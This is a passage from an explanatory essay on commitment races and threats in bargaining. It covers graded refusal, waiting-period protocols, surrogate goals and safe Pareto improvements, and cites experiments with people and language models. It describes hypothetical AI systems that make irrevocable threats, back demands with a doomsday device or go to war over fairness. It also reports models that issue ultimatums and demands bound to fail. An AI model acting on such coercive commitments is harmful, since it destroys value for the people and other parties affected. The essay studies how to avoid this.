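This extra harm changes the incentive to commit. Suppose that in the example with 10 units, each side also loses *H* if both are bound. Trying to commit against an opponent that is certain to try is now worthwhile only if *H* is less than 5(1 − *s*)/*s*, or about 0.56 when *s* is 0.9. Above that, the game becomes Chicken, because each side wants to try only if the other probably won't. In one equilibrium, each side tries just often enough to make the other indifferent between trying and not trying. With *H* = 100 and *s* = 0.9, each tries about 5 per cent of the time, and both end up bound about once in 440 meetings.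 Each then expects 4.76, far more than the 0.95 it could expect when a deadlock did no further harm.

Terrible threats can therefore reduce the average loss from conflict, but only if both sides judge each other correctly. If each believes the other almost never tries to bind itself, both will try, and 81 per cent of the time both will end up bound and lose 100 each. DiGiovanni's updateless agents could make this mistake if they started from different priors.

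Delay destroys value more gradually. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) replaced their irrevocable commitments with ones that lapse at random, which turns deadlock into a war of attrition. If each side's commitment lasts 100 days on average, the first of the two will lapse after an average of 50 days. If that side then settles immediately, and each day of delay reduces the surplus by 1 per cent, the two sides lose a third of the surplus on average before they agree.

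In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), negotiators who fail to agree make new demands in the next round, and the penalty for giving in grows with the size of the concession. Delay in this model has an upper limit, and the eventual agreement divides everything. In some equilibria, negotiators start with extreme demands and soften them over time. If the negotiators know each other well enough to abandon any plan that would leave both worse off, they agree at once.

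Delays get longer when more people have to agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) study groups in which each member can try to commit, for one round, to rejecting any share below one it chooses. When unanimity is required, there is always an equilibrium in which members demand so much that they can agree only if at most one is committed. If each attempt to commit succeeds half the time, the chance of agreement in any round is 50 per cent for three members, 19 per cent for five and 1 per cent for ten.

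If the group can decide without one of its members, the delay disappears. Whoever makes the proposal leaves out the member who demands the most, so members compete to ask for less. This doesn't help in a dispute between two sides, such as a mayor and her blackmailer, because neither can be left out.

A third loss comes from commitments that stay in force after the reason for them has gone. Suppose two sides have 10 units to divide, and each commits to accepting no less than 5. If the total unexpectedly falls to 8, both get nothing, even though each demanded only half of the original total and would now accept 4. If totals of 10 and 8 were equally likely, committing to 5 gives each side 2.5 on average, while committing to 4 would have secured each side at least 4.

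Commitments between people often have loopholes that limit this loss. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of a country that bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per head. If new evidence shows its emissions are higher than it thought, it has an excuse to reconsider. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to make binding commitments could leave no recourse when the stakes are high. A loophole makes a commitment less convincing, so an agent trying to win a commitment race has a reason to close it.

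### When a reputation is worth the loss

A target that refuses a committed demander may recover its loss later if others hear of the refusal and don't threaten the target themselves. The mayor loses 90 more by refusing than by paying. Suppose one refusal would end all further threats, while paying once would mean paying 10 to every later blackmailer too, with a probability *p* of another threat after each one. Refusing would then save her an expected 10 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which covers the 90 only if *p* is at least 90 per cent, meaning that she expects at least nine more threats. If her refusal would stop only half of them, she needs to expect at least eighteen.

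The boss can make the same calculation about his own reputation. He loses 1 by exposing a mayor who refuses, but this may persuade a later mayor to pay him 20. If he would otherwise never be paid again, he needs only about a 5 per cent chance of another opportunity to make carrying out his threat worthwhile. So the boss has a reason to build a reputation in many situations where the mayor does not. The baron, who loses 100 each time, needs a chance of about 91 per cent, roughly the same as the countess.

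When both sides expect to face many other opponents, both may be right to hold out and accept the loss. A bank may refuse a ransom, and a gang may then destroy its files, each to build a reputation that will help in its next negotiation. Abreu and Gul's flexible bargainers also hold out to influence what their opponents believe about them, though they care only about the current dispute.

*Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment and AI agents, notes that a reputation requires patient players and accurate monitoring. Blackmail is hard to monitor because a payment can be hidden. If the mayor refuses, her exposure is public, and other blackmailers may infer from it that she didn't pay. But nobody can blackmail her with the same secret again, so her new reputation protects her only if she has other secrets.

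If the game ends after a single encounter, *p* is zero and a reputation has no value. The two sides may never deal with anyone again, or the threatened harm may leave nobody to benefit, as when both men on Parfit's island died over a coconut. A state that refuses to surrender and is destroyed by nuclear weapons cannot use its reputation in later disputes. Its refusal might still help any other states that survive, but not its own future security. An updateless agent may refuse even then, but it cannot count the loss as an investment in later encounters.

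### Experiments with people and language models

People in laboratories deadlock less often than the most pessimistic models predict. In experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues around 1980, pairs had until a deadline to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, and got nothing if they failed. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. Crawford (2013) reports in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* that between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions.

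When people knew only their own prize, nearly all split the tickets equally. When they knew both prizes, some argued for equal tickets and others for equal expected winnings, which would have given the person with the smaller prize 80 tickets. Disagreement was most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. That resembles Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which go to war because they measure fairness differently.

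In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let people make commitments that could not fail. A proposer and a responder had 12 euros to divide. If they didn't agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share, and in another both could commit at the same time. If everyone cared only about money, we would expect responders to insist on 10 euros in both versions.

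Instead, responders asked for about half, and even closer to half when proposers could commit too. Proposers also committed to about half, though they gained nothing by committing. In the late rounds, players lost almost no money in either version, whereas responders still rejected some proposals when nobody could commit. This fits the earlier calculation, in which reliable commitments protect an equal split if each side expects the other to insist on half. These people had probably learned to expect that long before the experiment, but AI systems might not share the expectation.

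No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let language models bind themselves to rival demands before either knew what the other had done. The nearest is *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which two models negotiated a contract before playing a board game and software then enforced it. When the models negotiated over points, the one that opened the negotiations got around 60 per cent of them, even on boards that gave neither player a strategic advantage, but the shares were close to equal when they negotiated over tiles. The opener's advantage resembles a first-mover advantage, but a contract took effect only if both players agreed to it, so they could not end up bound to conflicting contracts.

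In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models fought each other in a strategy game where each saw only part of the map. Of the 59 ultimatums they issued, their opponents refused 53, ignored 3 and accepted 3. The models also refused 43 of 46 proposed ceasefires. They were hard to intimidate, but a player that accepted an ultimatum lost the match, so unlike the mayor, it had little to gain by giving in.

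In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested what happens when a demander can count on a refusal. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One asked for a plan, and another put a single plan to the vote. Any of the three could veto it, which left every group with a fallback payoff. Two of the four possible plans benefited everyone. The proposer could see all the payoffs and was reminded in its instructions that it needed three votes.

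In 54 of 60 games, the proposer offered a plan that would have made one group worse off. Choosing at random, it would have done so only half the time. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, it made such an offer in 29 of 60 games. Across both sets of games, the representative of the group that would have been worse off vetoed all 83 harmful offers, and all three representatives accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone.

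Nobody in these games had made a binding commitment, and the vetoes were perfectly predictable from the payoffs. The proposer still made demands that were bound to fail, which hurt its own group as well as the others. A policy of refusal is supposed to deter a demander that can foresee the refusal, but here the proposer had the information to foresee it and often wasn't deterred.

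## Refusing often enough to remove the profit

A target can often deter a demander without always refusing. It only has to refuse often enough to make the demand unprofitable, and it may still be able to yield most of the time. *Graded refusal* means yielding with a probability just low enough that the demand brings the demander no profit.

To find that probability, let *F* be what the demander would get from a fair offer or from making no threat, *G* what he gets if the target yields, and *X* what he gets if it refuses. If the target yields with probability *p*, he averages *pG* + (1 − *p*)*X*. This equals *F* when

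*p* = (*F* − *X*) / (*G* − *X*)

The target yields slightly less often than this.

### Dividing ten units

In Yudkowsky's standard case, a demander asks for 6 of 10 units, the target thinks 5 is fair, and both get nothing if the target refuses. The formula gives an acceptance probability of 5/6. If the target accepts slightly less often than that, the demander averages just under 5 and the target averages about 3.33. The remaining 1.67 or so is the average loss from refusals.

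| Demand | Highest chance of accepting | Demander expects | Target expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 per cent | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71 per cent | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63 per cent | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56 per cent | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The target bears the whole loss, because the demander still averages 5. But the target does better than if it refused outright, which would leave it with nothing.

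A reader of Samin's essay suggested that the target accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so that an offer of 4 units would succeed 40 per cent of the time. This rule also makes an equal split the demander's best offer, but the target would reject half of all equal splits. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin replied that Yudkowsky's rule has the target accept as often as it can without becoming exploitable.

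In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) lowers the demander's average slightly as he demands more, by raising the fraction 5/6 to the power of 1.01. The demander then averages 4.99 if he demands 6 and 4.97 if he demands 9. If he averaged exactly 5 whatever he demanded, he would have no reason to prefer the fair offer. The decrease is small because, as Yudkowsky explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, he wants to limit losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed.

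The two AI systems dividing 12 units of computing power had a disagreement of this kind, with one insisting on 8 units and the other on 6. If neither gives way, both get nothing. If the second accepts the remaining 4 units three times in four, the first averages 6 units and the second averages 3.

### The baron and the crime boss

In the blackmail games, the demander gets 0 if he makes no threat. The baron gets 10 if the countess pays and -100 if she refuses, so she can pay up to 10 times in 11 without making blackmail profitable. The crime boss gets 20 if the mayor pays and -1 if the mayor refuses, so the mayor can pay only once in 21 times.

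The table shows how much each target loses by refusing this often against a committed demander. It includes two of the earlier examples in which the threat would hurt both sides equally.

| Target | Most often it can pay | Loss if it always pays | Average loss from graded refusal | Loss if it always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of the program that publishes a secret | 1,000 times in 1,001 | $1,000 | about $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
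| Countess | 10 times in 11 | 10 | 18.2 | 100 |
| AI system facing the market-crashing virus | 3 times in 5 | $100 million | $120 million | $150 million |
| Mayor | 1 time in 21 | 10 | 95.7 | 100 |

Graded refusal saves the countess most of what she would lose by refusing outright, but it hardly helps the mayor, who has to refuse almost every time because the boss loses so little by exposing her.

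In the first three cases, the demander gains exactly what the target pays, and both would lose the same amount if he carried out the threat. A target who uses graded refusal in these cases never loses more than twice the demand on average. The victim of the program should refuse outright only if the blackmailer misjudges refusers less than one time in a thousand, but with graded refusal the victim can tolerate mistakes about half the time.

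Graded refusal also makes some disagreements between updateless agents matter less. Outright refusal was better than making exceptions only if fewer than 10 per cent of demanders would threaten the target whatever its policy. For the countess, graded refusal raises that threshold to 55 per cent, so two countesses who put the share at 5 and 15 per cent would choose the same policy. For the mayor, the threshold rises only to about 10.4 per cent, so two mayors with those beliefs would still choose differently.

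Samin applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which each driver gets -100 from a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets -1. Samin treats 2 each as the fair result, which the drivers could average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve up to 97 per cent of the time under the rule. At that limit, the driver facing the commitment averages about -3.8.

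### What the target has to know

The target's own losses don't appear in the formula. Whether the mayor stands to lose 100 or a million, she can pay the boss at most once in 21 times without making his threat profitable. She needs to know what he gains and loses, but she doesn't have to compare his payoffs with hers.

In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky applies this idea to Muslim voters in the 2024 American election who objected to Kamala Harris's support for Israel. Suppose their votes would raise her chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and a fair concession would lower it by 1 point by losing her other voters. If she offers a smaller concession that lowers it by only half a point, they could vote for her with a probability that raises it by 1 point. She then gains half a point overall, instead of the full point she would gain from the fair concession.

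Misjudging the demander's payoffs can make threats profitable. If the mayor mistakes the crime boss for someone like the baron, she pays him 10 times in 11, and he averages about 18 per threat. A demander who expects graded refusal therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. Samin advises refusing outright if the target knows nothing about the demander's payoffs, and otherwise yielding rarely enough to be certain that the threat isn't profitable. This protects the countess from demanders who exaggerate, but if she has to allow for someone like the crime boss, she loses most of the benefit of graded refusal.

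The target also has to consider what the demander can do after a refusal. Suppose he asks for 9 of 10 units and, if that fails, offers an equal split. A commenter on Samin's essay pointed out that if the target accepts the first offer about half the time and always accepts the second, the demander averages about 7 and the target about 3. The formula allows for this if *X* includes what he expects from the second offer. Since he will get 5 anyway, any chance that she accepts the demand for 9 rewards him for making it.

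Samin similarly advises the target to reject opening offers from anyone who is likely to improve on them, and to apply the graded rule only to the last offer. But another commenter noted that people sometimes improve their offers for honest reasons, such as their alternative falling through. The target may not be able to tell whether this has happened or the first offer was a tactic.

### Demanders who don't foresee it

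Committing early gains a demander nothing against graded refusal, but the rule deters only demanders who know or correctly guess the odds of refusal. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post recommending the rule, objected that whoever commits first still has the advantage. The commenter imagined a demander who settled on a small offer before learning whom he would face, and who now leaves the target to decide at random whether to accept. If he offered 2 units, the target gets 1.25 on average. The demander would have done slightly better on average with a fair offer, but he has already committed to the small one.

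Graded refusal can also be hard to recognise. A countess who pays 10 times in 11 has a 62 per cent chance of paying five times in a row, so a baron who has watched her do this may conclude that she always pays. She has to tell people her odds in advance and convince them that she will keep to them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a manager of risk analysts who told his own manager how likely he was to stay in his job after each possible performance rating. He received an average rating, for which he had given a 90 per cent chance of staying, then rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He had offered to use a random number generator that could be checked afterwards, but his manager never saw the roll.

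A more serious weakness is that graded refusal makes blind commitment less risky. The baron loses 100 whenever he threatens an outright refuser, but he roughly breaks even against countesses who use graded refusal. If he can't tell these countesses from ones who always pay, he may as well threaten everyone.

Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Ultimatum Game*, where he calls agents that yield more readily "doves". If most agents accept 3 of the 10 units 70 per cent of the time, demanding 7 brings an average of 4.90, slightly less than the 5 from offering an equal split. If a dove accepts 3 units 90 per cent of the time, the same demand brings an average of 6.30. Once more than one agent in 14 is a dove, demanding 7 brings more on average than offering an equal split.

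The other agents can make up for the doves by refusing more often. In one set of experiments, people accepted $4 out of $10 in 79 per cent of cases, but $3 in only 45 per cent. If the other agents refused at those rates, nearly six agents in ten would have to be doves before demanding $7 became profitable. Yudkowsky thinks people are more vengeful than his rule prescribes, but that this may make sense if some of the people around them are easy to exploit. However, agents who refuse more often also destroy more value when a disagreement is honest.

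Again, how much the other targets have to adjust depends on what the demander can lose. If one countess in ten always pays, the others only have to lower their chance of paying from 90.9 to 89.9 per cent, which raises their average loss against a committed baron from 18.2 to 19.1. But if one mayor in ten always pays, the crime boss profits from threatening everyone even if all the others always refuse.

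### Punishing the target's standard

A target can use graded refusal to enforce any division it likes. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a target that publishes its odds should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another replied that this rule would backfire. The demander's best response is to offer two thirds, which the target would accept only four times in nine, so the target would average about 3 units. The target could fix this by always accepting 8 units or more and using graded refusal for anything lower. A demander who simply adapts would then offer 8.

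Under Soto's counter-policy, the demander uses the same method to punish the target for its standard of fairness. If he thinks his fair share is 7 units, he demands 7 from targets that agree with him, leaving them 3. He demands 8 from a target that thinks 5 is fair. With graded refusal, that target averages about 1.25 units, so it could more than double its payoff by adopting his standard.

This punishment costs him almost nothing. With Yudkowsky's gentle slope, he averages $4.98 when he demands $8 from this target, compared with $5 if he makes a fair offer. Yudkowsky answers that he would reject anything less than $9 from a player who did this. The demander could then no longer punish so cheaply, because he would get nothing unless he gave up nearly everything.

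But this answer requires the target to recognise the counter-policy. An honest demander who thinks 8 is his fair share makes the same demand, and the gentle slope was meant to limit the damage from such disagreements. To tell which kind of demander it faces, the target would have to know what he would have asked for if the target's standard had been different.

### Stepping down together

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested an earlier rule that didn't involve chance. An agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair. Each side makes a series of offers, starting with its own idea of a fair result. Each later offer is worse for both sides than the one before, and they settle where the two series meet.

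In the following example, the first side considers (100, 100) fair and the second considers (96, 104) fair. The first side's payoff comes first.

| Step | First side's offer | Second side's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (100, 100) | (96, 104) |
| 1 | (98, 99) | (95, 102) |
| 2 | (96, 98) | (94, 100) |
| 3 | (94, 97) | (93, 98) |
| 4 | (92, 96) | (92, 96) |

They settle on (92, 96). The second side would have got 100 by accepting the first side's opening offer, so it gained nothing by holding out for a standard that favours it, and neither did the first side. Unlike graded refusal, the procedure cannot end in conflict as long as the two series meet before either side stops making offers. But it requires a range of intermediate bargains, such as cooperating on fewer projects, and a blackmailer with a single secret may have nothing smaller to threaten.

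Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share, which in this example would be (96, 100). But each side's standard would then affect only the other's payoff, so it could lower the other's share, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. A commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose the outcome worse for the other side whenever two outcomes are equally good for themselves. Even a very small penalty for departing from the fair result would deter them. For the same reason, graded refusal has to leave the demander with slightly less than a fair offer would.

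DiGiovanni objected that an agent may not want to take part in the stepping-down procedure. In his example, an AI system called Clippy is bargaining with another called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a costly conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear that conflict and may demand more.

Suppose Clippy demands 60 of 100 units and expects Friendly to give way nine times in ten. Without the procedure, Clippy averages 54. If the procedure replaced only the remaining conflicts with a bargain worth 45 to Clippy, Clippy would average 58.5. But if Friendly stops giving way because conflict is no longer possible, Clippy gets 45 every time, so it would rather not take part.

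Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy stays out. DiGiovanni now calls this condition "participation independence". To trust the promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a negotiation that never takes place. CLR's 2026 agenda includes research into whether agents can make such arrangements work without verifying this precisely.

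## Delays, conditional commitments and less harmful threats

Graded refusal lowers the average loss from meeting a committed demander, but some clashes still happen. Several proposals are meant to limit the damage if both sides commit. Some let an agent withdraw a commitment that clashes with another, and others make the clash less destructive.

### Writing in exceptions

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that committing early is dangerous only because an agent may be wrong about the world, so the agent should make its commitment depend on what it knew at the time. For example, it could resolve to punish bullies unless it meets another agent with some particular commitment. The commenter thought the first agent needn't have imagined that commitment beforehand, as long as others could predict how it would react on learning of it.

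Kokotajlo answered that the agent still has to choose the exceptions. Choosing them well may take a long time, and others may commit in the meantime. While it thinks, the agent may realise that certain demanders will threaten it whatever it does. If it adds an exception for them, it gives others a reason to become demanders of that kind. The commenter thought only people and badly built AI systems would do this. Kokotajlo replied that an agent following evidential decision theory would do it too.

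An agent could commit to a procedure and leave the details open. It could promise to agree on the facts with any other agent it meets, and then apply the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But those are the two standards that led Kokotajlo's AI systems to war, so the agents would still have to settle which one to use. Another suggestion was to keep to the procedure unless the other side gives reasons that convince a separate part of the agent's reasoning. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that the separate part reasons from general principles. If it looked for the answer with the best consequences, a demander could convince it simply by being committed.

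The simplest exception applies only when demands are directly incompatible. In the example of two AI systems that each demand 60 per cent, each could promise to withdraw if it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains that the systems may leave out this exception because an agent that will visibly withdraw gives the other a reason to demand more.

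If two agents with the exception would split 10 units equally, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier choice between a modest claim and a demand for 6. An agent therefore does better by leaving out the exception if it is more than 80 per cent sure the other has included it.

### A waiting period

The Boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a clash before their commitments become final. It needs a record keeper, such as a blockchain or an international body, to record when each agent publishes a commitment. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. During that time, the agent sends the record keeper a decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The agent can't change this decision, and nobody can read it until the agent reveals it at the end of the period. An agent's decision may depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first.

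In the author's example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Each loses 100 in a crash, loses 20 by swerving, and gains 10 by going straight while the other swerves. One second into the race, Alice commits to going straight. Bob makes the same commitment a second later, without having seen hers. Both commitments stay tentative for a minute, and by the end of it each knows about the other's. Bob seals a decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't, and Alice seals a decision to keep her commitment. Bob therefore swerves and loses 20, while Alice gains 10.

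Bob could have refused to withdraw, hoping that Alice would. If she kept her commitment, he would lose 100 instead of 20. If she withdrew, he would get 10 either way. Being ready to withdraw is therefore at least as good for him, whatever she does. The same reasoning favoured exceptions when the mayor and the boss chose without knowing each other's policies. It has the same weakness here, because Alice will withdraw if she can predict that Bob never will. Keeping her commitment is better for her only if she thinks the chance that he will withdraw is above 8 in 11, or about 73 per cent.

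A further rule lets them look for something better. Bob could offer to stop, publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1. Alice can make her decision conditional on his keeping this new commitment, even though it becomes final after hers. She can also reject the offer and wait for a better one. She might keep doing this until they ran out of time, so the author suggests a deadline for new offers.

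Many of the protocol's details are meant to prevent new races. If agents could end the waiting period early, they would race to end it. An agent that immediately seals its decision hints that it doesn't intend to withdraw, so agents would race to seal theirs unless the rules made them wait. An agent might also try to frighten the other by revealing its decision early. The protocol discourages this by letting anyone who learns the decision too soon cancel the commitment. But the agent could announce its decision and pay a reliable third party to seal and submit it, and the author doesn't settle how to stop this.

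The race to publish first remains. In the example, winning it is worth 30, but losing it no longer has to mean a crash.

The protocol also can't undo a commitment made elsewhere. A boss who has already been to the hypnotist will carry out his threat whatever the record keeper says. The author considers this the hardest part of the proposal, because agents must find it easier or more convincing to commit through the protocol than outside it. They may also have to punish anyone who goes outside it. The author would like agents to adopt the protocol early, before some of them gain an advantage from ruthless commitments and have a reason to oppose it.

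### Redirecting the threat

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, and in the main examples they make the same demands as before.

One kind is the *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

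*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob lets an AI agent decide how to respond. He makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which is just as likely to work and would cost her the same to carry out. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

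The surrogate goal works only if Alice knows about it before she commits to the original threat, and the same is true of a policy of refusing threats. But refusal would take away her profit, so she would have a reason to commit before she learned of the policy. The surrogate goal doesn't change how much she can expect to gain, so she has nothing to gain by committing early or by avoiding learning about it.

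If Bob's agent treats both threats alike, Alice also has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that Alice can get the same concession with a threat that would cost her slightly less to carry out. If she isn't sure that the agent cares about burnt money, a larger saving could make up for the risk.

Her doubts would be reasonable, because once a refusal does Bob no harm, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice suspects that he has told it to, she will go back to threatening him with the advertisements.

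The researchers tested whether language models could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each of the final 101 scenarios contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing.

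Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better than simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a threat is aimed at the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten threat in a new session with no record of the first two steps. If the model could see those steps, it might refuse more readily because it would know that nobody will get hurt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The researchers did the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well newer models would do.

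### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

Agents can also agree on what to do if their demands prove incompatible. In *renegotiation*, each bargains as it would have anyway. If they clash and both are willing to renegotiate, they replace the conflict with an outcome better for both. DiGiovanni imagines one AI system that demands half the influence over a successor's values and another that demands 80 per cent and backs its demand with a doomsday device. If they clash, they could agree to fight for control without the device, or to simulate a war and honour the result. Single combat between champions is an older way of replacing a war with something less destructive.

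Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units and each may demand 6. They agree that if both demand 6, each will get 4 and they will discard the other 2, with everything else unchanged.

| | Other claims modestly | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim modestly | 5 each | 4 for the modest agent, 6 for the other |
| Demand 6 | 6 for the demander, 4 for the other | 4 each, instead of nothing |

If each agent demands 6 one time in five, as in the earlier example, they clash in one meeting out of 25. With the agreement, they still clash that often, but each agent's average rises from 4.8 to 4.96, because when both demand 6, each now gets only what it would have got by giving in.

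The improvement is safe as long as the agents keep making the same demands. But an agent that counts on the agreement may demand more. If *p* is the probability that the other agent is modest, demanding 6 is now worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*, while a modest claim is still worth 4 + *p*. Demanding 6 is better even if *p* is tiny. If both agents reason this way, both demand 6 every time and get 4, which is less than the 4.8 they averaged without the agreement.

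Giving them less after a clash would only partly solve this. If they got 2 each, there would be an equilibrium in which each demanded 6 a third of the time and averaged about 4.67, still below 4.8. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

### When agents would choose to renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* when agents would agree to renegotiate. In their model, the agents submit programs simultaneously, and the programs can read each other before they act.

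In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both users get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. An assistant that can renegotiate starts by checking whether the other can too. It then works out what their original programs would have done. If those programs would have failed to agree, and both assistants propose the same better outcome, such as the third slot, they take it. Otherwise they follow their original programs.

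An agent never loses by adding renegotiation to its program if it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. Not punishing it means that the other program treats the new program as it would have treated the original, unless the two programs renegotiate.

But the agents may want to renegotiate to different outcomes, which would bring back the problem they were trying to solve. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and choose from those that both accept. An agreement is *efficient* if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Each agent can offer outcomes that give the other agent at most what that agent would get from its worst efficient agreement or what it would get anyway, whichever is higher. Such an offer gives the other agent no reason to bargain harder. If agents are certain that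 nobody will punish these offers, they have no reason to leave them out. When both include them, each gets at least as much as in its own worst efficient agreement. In the meeting example, this guarantees each user 1.

In the mayor's game, the efficient outcomes are that nobody makes a threat and that the mayor pays. The guarantee would therefore be -10 for her and 0 for the boss. She could, for example, destroy 10 of her own money instead of giving it to him. If she refused a committed boss, she would then lose 10 instead of 100, and he would still gain nothing by threatening her. She would lose no more by refusing than by paying, so she would no longer have a reason to make exceptions. That is also why the boss might not agree to renegotiate. If he expects to meet many mayors who make exceptions, he won't want to reduce what they lose by refusing.

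The guarantee can be weak. If an efficient agreement could give one side everything, the other is guaranteed only what it would have after surrendering everything. That still helps if the alternative is a war that would leave each side worse off than if it had surrendered everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, even over many rounds of renegotiation. Each agent may make only tiny concessions because it expects the other to make a large one at the end.

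Real agents may not meet the model's conditions, which are that they know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but DiGiovanni has yet to check this carefully. The published procedure also has a flaw. It offers a fallback even to an agent that has started to bargain harder, so that agent has little to lose by doing so. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this.

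### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to verify how an agent would have bargained in other circumstances, especially if the agent decides in their head. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for improvements that need only promises whose violation others could detect afterwards. A court could enforce such promises, or the parties could stake their reputations on them.

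In their example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy. Before doing either, they could agree to play a *token game*. Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They then do what they agreed in advance for that combination, using a public lottery where necessary. They could agree, for instance, that if both write "navy", a lottery will decide between a real war and joint control with equal probability.

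| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the token game | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy | 5 for that country, 0 for the other | 5 for that country, 2 for the other |
| Both send their navies | -10 each | -4 each |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (The paper gives the last one as -5.5, which doesn't fit this formula and is evidently a mistake.) No result is worse for either country than it was without the token game. The formula also keeps the differences between payoffs in proportion, so with or without the token game, a country should choose its navy if it thinks there is more than a 10 in 13 chance that the other will announce. The token game therefore doesn't encourage larger demands, unlike the agreement to take 4 units each.

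The countries can raise the other payoffs only because their usual claims leave out some outcomes with a higher total value. They can reach those outcomes by claiming the whole passage, including each other's waters, which neither would ordinarily do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this kind of rescaling can't work between two players if two or more of their usual outcomes are already efficient. In the division of 10 units, every outcome except the clash is efficient, so a token game can't help.

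To improve only the clash, the agents would need to credibly reveal what they would have done and jointly commit to act on that information. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the agents might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, but this again requires the agents to prove how they would have behaved. Another option is *disarmament*, in which agents promise not to use certain actions. Others can easily check such a promise, but deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly for every large game.

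### Adopting the safety net first

Both sides have to arrange a safe Pareto improvement before they are locked into a conflict, but neither has to act before the other. Surrogate goals may have to come even earlier. According to DiGiovanni, they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

Suppose the mayor plans to let an AI agent deal with blackmailers from next month, and to give it the surrogate goal of keeping the crime boss from burning his own money. If she orders it now to refuse every blackmailer, she expects the refusals to do her no harm. The boss then has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten to expose her, as before. If she gives the agent its new goal first and lets it choose its own policy, the agent will mind when he burns his money, so it will have as much reason to avoid provoking him as she had when he threatened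 to expose her.

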